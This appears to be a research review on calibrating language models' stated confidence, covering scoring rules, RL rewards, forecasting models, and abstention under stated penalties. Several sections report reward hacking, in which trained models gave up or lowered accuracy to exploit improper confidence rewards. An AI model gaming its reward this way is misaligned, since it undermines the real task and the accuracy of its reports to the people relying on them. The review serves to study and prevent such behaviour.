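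Most of the improvement in the Brier score of the model trained on the joint score, from 0.37 to 0.21 on HotpotQA, could have come from learning its average accuracy. If it had stated that average, 62%, for every answer, it would have scored about 0.235. The rest of the improvement came from telling right answers from wrong ones. It did this moderately well. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right answer about 69% of the time.

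The gains on unfamiliar questions are more impressive, because the model's accuracy on HotpotQA is a poor guide to its accuracy on science problems. Training on correctness alone made calibration on the other sets worse than before training, while the joint score roughly halved the calibration error. The error was still 0.21, so someone using the model on a new kind of question couldn't assume its percentages were accurate. Damani and colleagues suggest that calibration carried over because the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, has to keep revising its confidence during training as its accuracy improves, and uses the same internal mechanisms to solve a problem and to judge the solution.

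Damani and colleagues got similar results when they trained on mathematics, where the joint score reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. In one variation, they first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This produced the best calibration but sharply reduced accuracy on other subjects. They suspect that the extra examples made the model forget some of what it knew, which is unrelated to exploiting the score.

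Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that allow hacking but, as Tan and colleagues note, found no concrete evidence of hacking when they trained for correctness and calibration together. The later experiments make this less surprising, because if Tan and colleagues had used only BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, they too might have concluded that the doubled penalty was harmless.

### Giving up when it doesn't pay

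Models sometimes give up even under a score that never rewards giving up. Chandak and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to forecast world events by stating an answer and a probability. To make the training questions, they used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date.

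They compared three rewards: correctness alone, the joint score, and the joint score plus another point for each correct answer. Training on correctness alone made the model so overconfident that its joint score was negative, worse than if it had stated 0% confidence every time. Training on the joint score fixed the overconfidence and raised accuracy, but the third reward produced the highest accuracy and matched the joint score's calibration on the questions used to compare them.

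The model trained on the joint score answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, in about 40% of its responses. This fell to about 4% with the extra point.

This looks like the behaviour that Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking, but under the joint score a serious attempt always has a higher expected reward than giving up. The advantage is tiny for unlikely guesses, though. It is 0.0025 for a guess with a 5% chance of being correct, compared with 0.0525 when the extra point is added. Random variation in training can easily hide such a small difference, and the model stops making guesses it might have learned from.

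A result from Tan and colleagues may have a similar cause. One of their safe rewards, which weights every confidence threshold equally, cut accuracy on DeepMath from 53% to 33% on easy problems, from 39% to 23% on medium ones and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. This reward never rewards giving up, but it gives less than the joint score does for an answer that will probably be wrong. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success scores 0.09 instead of 0.16. The explanation is uncertain, because this reward did little harm on other datasets. The DeepMath losses were no larger on hard problems than on easy ones, unlike the losses on modified HotpotQA under the unsafe rewards.

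Showing that a model is exploiting a loophole therefore requires checking whether its behaviour increases its reward. A fall in accuracy, or even a rise in "Unknown" answers, is not enough on its own.

### What the forecasting model learned

Chandak and colleagues trained their final model, OpenForecaster-8B, with the reward that included the extra point. They tested it on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, after the period its training questions covered, and it got about a third of them right. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model about fifteen times its size, on the joint score. It was more accurate than the still larger Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than some other large models. Its calibration also improved on standard tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

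One of their examples shows how a model can improve its score without knowing more. The question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025, and the answer was India. The original model said South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. Partway through training it still said South Korea, but with 60% confidence, and scored −0.36. Later it said China with 30% confidence and scored −0.09. All three answers were wrong, but someone who relied on the last would have been much less misled.

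Training made the model's probabilities more consistent on average, but less consistent on one check. Chandak and colleagues tested whether its answers to related yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028 fitted together. Their detailed results show that inconsistencies fell on average by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the main text reports larger improvements of 44% and 19%. But on the check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, inconsistencies rose by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second. The reward scores each forecast separately, so it gives no direct incentive for consistency between forecasts.

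### Training only the probability

The loophole disappears if the model can't choose the answer. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on yes-or-no questions about future events, for which it stated only a probability. This setup needs no reward for correctness in addition to the Brier penalty.

Chandak and colleagues made the same distinction within a single training run. They used the joint score with the extra point for their open questions and the Brier penalty alone for 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

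A drawback of training on yes-or-no questions is that a model with bad reasoning still has a good chance of being right. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 of them, it improved at yes-or-no forecasting but hardly at all on open questions, where its joint score rose from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on the same number of open questions raised that score to 0.086 but did not improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts. A mixture of the two gave the best compromise.

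Tan and colleagues describe two methods from other researchers that train models to state a confidence in their answers without also rewarding the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) used a logarithmic reward with a capped penalty. *ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Brier penalty that works with a fixed list of confidence levels, and applied it in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prepared examples instead of rewarding its own attempts. Both put calibration ahead of accuracy. Such a method is safe if training can't change the answers, because the model can then improve its score only by stating better confidences. If the reward can also change the answers, the method has the same flaw that brought accuracy to zero in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

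### When the algorithm undoes the rule

A proper reward can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified such a distortion in GRPO. Standard GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards so that every question has a similar influence on training.

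Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a model has made two forecasts, one of 65% and one of 75%. Their Brier penalties are:

| Outcome | Penalty for 65% | Penalty for 75% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (70% of the time) | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 0.06 to the higher forecast |
| Dry (30% of the time) | 0.4225 | 0.5625 | 0.14 to the lower forecast |

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a model forecasts either 75% or 65%. The 75% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.06 when the event happens, and the 65% forecast has the better score by 0.14 when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, both advantages come to 0.042 ($0.7 \times 0.06$ and $0.3 \times 0.14$), so on average training does not push the model's forecasts away from 70%.

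Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages equal in size. With only two forecasts, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so the gap becomes 2 whether it rains or not. With a 70% chance of rain, the higher forecast gains $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ on average and the lower one $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. Training therefore pushes the forecast up, and does so again at 80% and 90%. With larger groups the two advantages are only approximately equal, but training still pushes the forecast in the same direction. The division turns the Brier score into something close to the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an improper rule that rewards false certainty.

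This calculation applies when every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, as with a question about tomorrow's weather. The effect is harder to work out when a model gives eight different answers, some right and some wrong. Tan and colleagues still left the division out to avoid this bias. Chandak and colleagues left it out to make training more stable, and they say that Damani and colleagues and Turtel's group had also left it out.

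If a model becomes overconfident after training on the Brier score, the developer should check the algorithm before concluding that the model ignored or exploited the rule.

### Did the models understand the rule?

The experiment by Tan and colleagues gives little reason to think that their models had worked out how to beat the score, although they came to behave as if they had. The researchers told Qwen 2.5 in the prompt that higher confidence would raise its score for a correct answer and lower it for an incorrect one, and asked it to maximise its score, but they gave it no formula. They used the same prompt with every reward, from correctness alone, which ignored confidence, to the doubled Brier penalty. A model therefore couldn't have learned from the prompt whether giving up would increase its reward. The differences in behaviour between rewards must have come from training, and the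 reinforcement of responses that earned more reward is enough to explain them.

OpenForecaster is a less clear case because its published prompts do state the rule. They name the Brier score, give a formula for it that equals the joint score minus one point, and work through an example. They also tell the model, in capital letters, that it has to maximise its score.

The model mentioned the rule at least once when explaining an answer. The question was which Australian state besides New South Wales a storm would affect. Less than a third of the way through training, the model wrote that a higher probability is better if it is correct and a lower one if it is wrong, and added, "I need to be honest about my confidence." It chose Victoria, with a probability of 60%, and was right. A later version of the model chose Queensland and was wrong.

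Honest reporting is the best strategy under this rule, so the model drew the right conclusion. But it didn't calculate anything, and a model that had only learned to repeat such sentences would have written the same. The model also wrote this summary on request after it had finished thinking, so the summary may not show how it arrived at 60%.

We also can't tell from OpenForecaster's good calibration whether the prompt had any effect. The training reward included an extra point for correct answers, which the formula in the prompt lacks, but both favour giving the most likely answer with an honest probability. Training would therefore have pushed the model in the same direction whether or not it used the prompt. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to give one trained model several prompts whose rules call for different answers, and check whether its answers change to match each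 rule.

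## Do models change their probabilities when told the Brier score applies?

A model that assigns an answer a 70% chance of being correct will report 70% if it is honest. It will also report 70% if it optimises only its Brier score, and probably if it ignores the stated rule. Comparing its answers with and without the rule therefore can't distinguish these cases. Any of the three could explain good calibration under a stated Brier rule, such as OpenForecaster's.

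To tell them apart, researchers need to state a rule under which honesty isn't the best policy. The table shows which report earns the best expected score under six rules:

| Rule in the prompt | Best report if the belief is 70% | Best report if the belief is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 70% | 30% |
| Logarithmic score | 70% | 30% |
| Absolute error | 100% | 0% |
| Cubed error | 60% | 40% |
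| Brier score plus a bonus of $0.2q$ | 80% | 40% |
| Brier score minus a charge of $0.2q$ | 60% | 20% |

An honest model reports 70% and 30% in every row. A score-maximising model moves its two reports further apart under absolute error and closer together under cubed error, raises both with the bonus, and lowers both with the charge. A model that just becomes more cautious whenever a prompt mentions scoring will move its reports towards 50% under all six rules, including the Brier score.

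Absolute error gives the strongest test because a model whose estimate is 70% can lower its expected penalty by 0.12 by reporting 100%. With the bonus, exaggerating by the best amount improves the expected score by only 0.01, but the ten-point shift this should cause would still be easy to detect. If repeated answers to one question typically vary by about ten points, 200 questions are enough to measure a uniform shift to within about two points.

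Swapping the Brier score for the logarithmic score is much less informative, because a model does best under both by reporting the probability it believes. A model might lower its report from 99% to 90% when it reads that the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it believed 99%, this would worsen its expected score, much as the students who were shown their payoffs reduced their chances of winning by moving their reports towards 50%.

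Researchers also need to know the model's belief. They can give it a problem with a known probability, such as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of 100 balls are red, or treat its answer to a plain prompt as its belief. They should tell the model to get the best score it can. Otherwise, a model that reports its belief when scored by absolute error may just be following the instruction to state a probability. They should also ask the model separately which report would score best, because a model that can't work this out will look the same as one that can but still reports its belief.

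### Squared error against absolute error

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the absolute-error part of this test in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For each case, the models estimated the chance that a patient had a condition. The four sets of 200 cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, and the researchers asked about every case five times.

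The plain prompt described the patient and asked for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". A second prompt added that the estimates would be evaluated by mean squared error (the Brier score) and described the formula in words. A third did the same for absolute error, though a later version of the paper leaves out those results. A fourth stated no scoring rule but told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from how common the condition is and updating on the evidence.

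The table gives the root-mean-square change from the plain prompt, in percentage points, averaged over the four sets. This measure gives large changes extra weight. The second column shows how much a model's answers varied when it received the plain prompt repeatedly.

| Model | Variation between repeated plain answers | Change when told squared error | Change when told absolute error | Change when told to use Bayesian reasoning |
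|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 26.6 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating either scoring rule to GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 changed the model's probabilities by about as much as asking the same question again.

That comparison may be slightly too generous, because the table's caption indicates that the five answers to each case were averaged before the prompts were compared, which would remove much of the random variation. Chance alone would then have produced changes of about 7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and about 6 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1. By that standard, the added text did shift some answers a little. But squared error and absolute error produced changes of almost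 the same size, so there is no sign that the difference between the rules mattered.

If told that absolute error applied, a score-maximising model would have moved each answer to the nearer extreme, 0 or 100%. Yamin and colleagues chose the heart cases so that the true probabilities were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100%. If a model's plain answers had the same spread, moving them to the extremes would have produced a typical change of 29 points. GPT-5 with high reasoning typically changed its answers on these cases by 4.4 points when told that absolute error applied, and by 4.6 when told that squared error did. A typical change of 4.4 points means that at most about 2% of its answers can have moved by 30 points or more. On the diabetes cases, where it changed most, the limit is about 6%. GPT-5 could have been maximising its score under absolute error only if nearly all its plain answers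 were already close to 0 or 100%.

Llama's results are harder to interpret. On the diabetes cases, its repeated plain answers varied by only 4 points, but its answers changed by 25 points when it was told squared error applied and by 26 when told absolute error did. A score-maximising model whose plain answers were honest would not have changed them under squared error. The similar changes suggest that Llama is sensitive to any change in the prompt, but the figures don't show direction, so it may instead have moved towards the extremes under one rule and somewhere else under the other.

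The wording also favoured honesty, because both scoring prompts ended with a request for the model's "best probability estimate" and neither included an instruction to minimise the loss. Even a model that understood absolute error could have stated its belief to comply with that request. The experiment therefore shows that stating a rule didn't override a request for an honest probability, at least in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It didn't test how these models would respond if told that only the score mattered.

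### Can a researcher pay a model?

In experiments with people, researchers offer money and assume that participants want more of it. Yamin and colleagues argue that researchers can't safely make a similar assumption about a language model, because any particular assumption about what it values would be hard to justify and it is difficult to make a reward credible in a simulation. Their own prompts stated the scoring rule in a sentence, but the model gained nothing from a low loss.

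They therefore based their main tests on the models' decisions. In separate conversations, they asked each model for a probability and for a diagnosis, which it could decline to give. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 60% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in half of them. If its decisions depend only on that 60% and random variation, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

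All 16 combinations of model and medical condition failed one version of this test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each model's decisions from its stated probability, then checked how much the prediction improved when they added the patient's true condition. The improvement ranged from nothing to about 23%, and for GPT-5 with high reasoning from 0.2% to 11.5%. Rounding could explain some of this improvement, since a model may state 60% whether it believes 58% or 62%.

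The stated probabilities still had some meaning. When the models had to choose between "ill" and "not ill", higher stated probabilities almost always went with more frequent diagnoses of illness. The only statistically significant exceptions came from Llama on the diabetes cases.

These results show that the plain answer is an imperfect measure of a model's belief. This matters little under absolute error, because the best report is 100% for any belief above 50%. It would matter more in a test with a small bonus, where the expected shift is only ten points and an error of several points in the estimated belief could hide much of it.

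People aren't fully consistent either. In a 2022 experiment cited by Yamin and colleagues, more than half of the participants failed a similar test of whether their beliefs stayed the same when the task changed.

### A game that shows models their scores

Perhaps a model needs to see the rule applied before it responds. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, adapted a game that trains people to judge their own confidence. A player answers questions with two options, picks one of six confidence levels, and gains or loses points. The researchers used two versions of the scoring table. The last two rows below add the expected score of a player who believes that its answer has a 70% chance of being correct:

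| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, both versions | 0 | 26 | 49 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| Wrong answer, symmetric version | 0 | −26 | −49 | −68 | −85 | −99 |
| Wrong answer, exponential version | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Expected score, symmetric version | 0 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Expected score, exponential version | 0 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 8.0 | −10.1 | −99.9 |

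The exponential version is a rescaled logarithmic score, so it rewards honesty. The symmetric version doesn't, because a player who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong does best to claim 99%, just as absolute error rewards a claim of certainty. The experiment compared a proper rule with an improper one, although Fang and colleagues presented the two versions as a milder and a harsher penalty for overconfidence.

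The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model first answered ordinary test questions and gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. It then played the game, and after each question it saw its score, its accuracy, its average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." Finally, it answered the test questions again with a summary of its game results in the prompt. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and from the chemistry and computer science parts of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

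The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every case:

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after symmetric game | ECE after exponential game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
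| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores improved in every case too. By comparison, asking a model whether its previous answer was correct changed the ECE by at most about 0.02. But the models remained badly overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and their accuracy there fell by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The scoring tables can't have rewarded that loss, because under both, a correct answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one at the same confidence.

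The two games had opposite incentives for a player who was fairly but not completely sure, but similar effects. On average, the ECE fell by 0.074 after the symmetric game and 0.085 after the exponential one. The exponential game did better for three models and slightly worse for the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B. When Fang and colleagues repeated one symmetric-game experiment five times, the ECE varied by about 0.006 between runs, so several of the differences between the games could be due to chance.

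The improper rule did little to make the models claim near-certainty, as Llama 3.1 70B's results on TriviaQA show. Its average confidence was probably about 98% before the symmetric game. After the game, it answered 81% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.10, so its average confidence can't have been higher than about 91%. A score-maximising model would have claimed 99% whenever it thought its answer was more likely right than wrong.

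In a published example of the symmetric game, the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B the goal of maximising its total score. The model stated confidences of 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%, got four of the five questions right and scored 221 points. It would have scored 297 by claiming 99% every time.

The feedback could explain the improvement more simply. A model told it is overconfident can lower its confidence without consulting the scoring table. The prompt also included the advice that the key to playing well was to state confidence honestly, which is true of the exponential game but false of the symmetric one. If the models followed this advice and the feedback, both games should have had roughly the effects that Fang and colleagues found.

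More feedback helped one of the two models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.62 to 0.58 after a five-question symmetric game and to 0.56 after fifty questions. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.26 to 0.23 and then to 0.21. Qwen 2.5 7B improved about as much after five questions as after fifty.

The experiment can't show how much the stated rule contributed, because every model that read a scoring table also received feedback. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group that sees the table but no results, and another that sees its accuracy and average confidence but no table. They would also have to score the second round of test questions. Those came after the games had ended, so a model that followed the rule during play had no particular reason to keep following it.

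### Direct instructions to be cautious

Models may still be able to change their stated confidence on request, despite their weak response to scoring rules. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told models how confident to sound. In their most cautious prompt, they asked a model to adopt "a very cautious approach" and assign low confidence to most of its answers.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence on object-counting questions and was right about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, it was right on about 90% of the answers it gave 100% confidence and about 10% of those it gave 10%. The cautious prompt therefore lowered its confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

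Zhou and colleagues gave models instructions at five levels, from "very cautious" to "very confident". Llama 3's stated confidences shifted gradually across these levels on questions about law and everyday reasoning. In their full method, they asked each question at all five levels and lowered the average confidence if the answers or confidences were inconsistent. This reduced GPT-3.5's average calibration error from 41.8% to 20.7% over seven sets of questions, but it doesn't show how much the cautious instruction alone would reduce the error.

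These models are older than the ones Yamin and colleagues tested. But prompting could change the newer models' probabilities too, since the instruction to use Bayesian reasoning had a larger effect on all of them than either scoring rule did.

An instruction to be cautious indicates which way the model should shift its probabilities. To respond to an absolute-error rule, the model must first work out that reporting 0 or 1 minimises its expected loss, and then report that instead of its own estimate. A model might not change its probabilities because it never did this calculation, or because it did and reported its own estimate anyway. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the model to show which report has the lowest expected loss before it answers.

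SteerConf also shows why a scoring rule must be worded carefully. A table with a 564-point penalty may act as a warning and make a model more cautious, even if the model does no arithmetic with it. An experiment that finds lower confidence under such a table should therefore also test an equally long and alarming rule that rewards higher confidence.

### Scoring rules in forecasting prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a scoring-rule prompt on yes-or-no questions about future events. It was one of 37 prompts they compared with a plain request for a probability. They gave 100 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

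| Prompt | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Scoring rule | +0.006 | 14.8 points |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 | 16.0 points |
| High personal stakes | +0.004 | 14.2 points |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

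Forecasts were slightly worse with the scoring-rule prompt, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error was about 0.005, so the results are compatible with anything from an improvement of 0.004 to a deterioration of 0.016. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the prompt is unlikely to have improved the scores by more than about 2%.

The forecasts also moved slightly away from 50%, but this wasn't specific to the scoring rule. With 35 of the 37 added prompts, the forecasts were at least as far from 50% as with the plain request, so almost any extra text seems to make these models' forecasts slightly more extreme. A researcher who compared only the scoring-rule prompt with the plain request might wrongly attribute the shift to the rule.

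Only two prompts had statistically significant effects, and both made the forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, and the other asked the model to propose, evaluate and select forecasts. The Bayesian prompt also moved the forecasts furthest from 50%. In a second study, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues found no prompt that reliably improved accuracy. They suggest that rewording prompts alone helps little with a task as complex as forecasting.

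Small misreports barely affect the Brier score, so the score is a poor way to detect whether a model responded to a rule. If a prompt shifted every forecast by five points, up or down at random, the average penalty would rise by only half the standard error in this study. Researchers can learn much more from the individual forecasts. Under a rule that rewards exaggeration, for example, they can check whether forecasts of 70% rise and forecasts of 30% fall, without waiting for the outcomes.

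## Do models abstain when a stated penalty makes answering a bad bet?

Under the Brier score, a model does best by stating the probability it believes, whether or not anyone tells it the rule. But if a test lets a model abstain and deducts points for errors, the best choice depends on the numbers in the rule. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if the penalty for an error is one point and abstain if it is three. Researchers can therefore keep the questions the same, change the stated penalty, and see whether the model's decisions change.

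As before, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, so answering pays only if the chance of being correct, $p$, is above the threshold $t$. The average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The table applies the rule to a model that answers every question and gets 60% of them right:

| Threshold, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score |
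|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39 |

Suppose this model states 90% confidence and the threshold is 75%. At that confidence, its expected score for answering is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points per question, so it answers, but its actual average is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. It would have scored higher by always abstaining, yet it followed the rule correctly given its stated confidence. A score below zero therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the penalty. Raising the threshold to 95% would help distinguish overconfidence from ignoring the rule, because an overconfident model that follows the rule would stop answering, while a model that ignores it would continue.

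Some prompts give credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors, with 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version, so both versions reward the same decisions. Each value of $t$ tests one of the many thresholds that the Brier score combines.

Over a whole test, let $c$ be the share of questions the model answers and $a$ its accuracy on those. Its average score is

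$$\frac{c\,(a-t)}{1-t}$$

so a negative score means that the model got less than a share $t$ of its answers right. Penalties of 3 and 99 produce scores of very different sizes, so researchers often multiply the score by $1-t$, which leaves $c\,(a-t)$. This scaled score is zero for a model that always abstains, and $a-t$ for one that always answers.

### Frontier models told the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt because most tests don't reward models for expressing uncertainty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On the other nine, guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score but not lower it.

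They then stated the rule to four frontier models, the most capable of their time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of obscure factual knowledge. After each question, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold $t$ of 50%, 75% or 90%, and stated the credit for abstaining. In a further condition, the prompt told the model never to abstain.

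The table shows the average scores when the penalty for an error was one point. The first column of scores estimates what each model would have scored by answering every question, based on its accuracy when told never to abstain.

| Model | Answering everything | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
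| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the rule, but they were still far from choosing perfectly which questions to answer. GPT-5 would have scored about 0.50 if it had answered exactly the questions it could get right.

Models also abstained more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. By the formula above, each model got fewer than 75% of its answers right at the 75% threshold and fewer than 90% right at the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. It could also mean that the models raised their standards too little as the penalty grew, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

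A direct instruction can strongly change how often a model abstains, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right. When the prompt said never to abstain, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could follow this instruction without estimating its chance of being right, which it would have to do under a 75% confidence threshold.

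### Penalties without a stated threshold

The prompt in that study included the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated only the points, so a model had to work out the threshold itself. Their prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for replying "ABSTAIN" and a stated penalty for an error, and asked for the model's best answer and its confidence. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%.

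They tested ten models on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems that current models mostly solve).

The models answered almost everything, however large the penalty. The table gives results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. At those penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The third column shows how often the model made the best decision given its own stated confidence. The last column shows the scaled score it would have earned if a program had made that decision for it.

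| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted it | Scaled score | Scaled score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano most clearly failed to act on its stated confidence, which averaged only 51%. It kept answering even when the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Qwen3-Next had the same problem, but it was also so overconfident that it would have lost heavily even if it had followed its stated confidence exactly.

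The models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose. It should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. This also means the models didn't justify answering by claiming more confidence when the penalty was higher.

Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This changed almost nothing, and they conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. But the longer prompt still included a request for the model's best answer and didn't specify how much confidence was enough, so a model might have been following that request even when answering lowered its score.

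According to Moon's review, other studies found that models responded partially to stated penalties. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) stated the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their pattern of refusals did not earn the most points possible. In *Honesty over accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) also found that stated penalties had only a partial effect on abstention. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining separately from the penalty for errors, and found that models responded far more to the reward.

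That last result is odd for a score-maximising model. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores $r$ and an error scores $-L$, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct, $p$, is above $(r+L)/(1+L)$. The threshold is 50% both for an abstention reward of 0.5 with no penalty and for a penalty of 1 with no reward. A model that responds much more to one than to the other is reacting to the wording of the scoring rule as well as its value.

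### A threshold given as an instruction

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models a confidence threshold instead of points. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. In the prompt, they told the model to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, then answer if that chance was above the threshold, or reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

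GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it did give became more accurate. To find out how it weighed its confidence against the threshold, the researchers first measured that confidence on the same questions without the option to abstain. They used the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, and rescaled them using a separate set of questions to match how often it was right. They then fitted a formula to its decisions. At confidence $C$, in per cent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold was about

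$$T = 1.8\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining at $T = C$. With 80% confidence, it would always answer at thresholds of 10% and 50%, and always abstain at 90%. GPT-4o's decisions changed gradually, and at that confidence it reached an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of only 46%. By the fitted formula, it would abstain about 24% of the time at a threshold of 10%, 53% at a threshold of 50% and 80% at a threshold of 90%.

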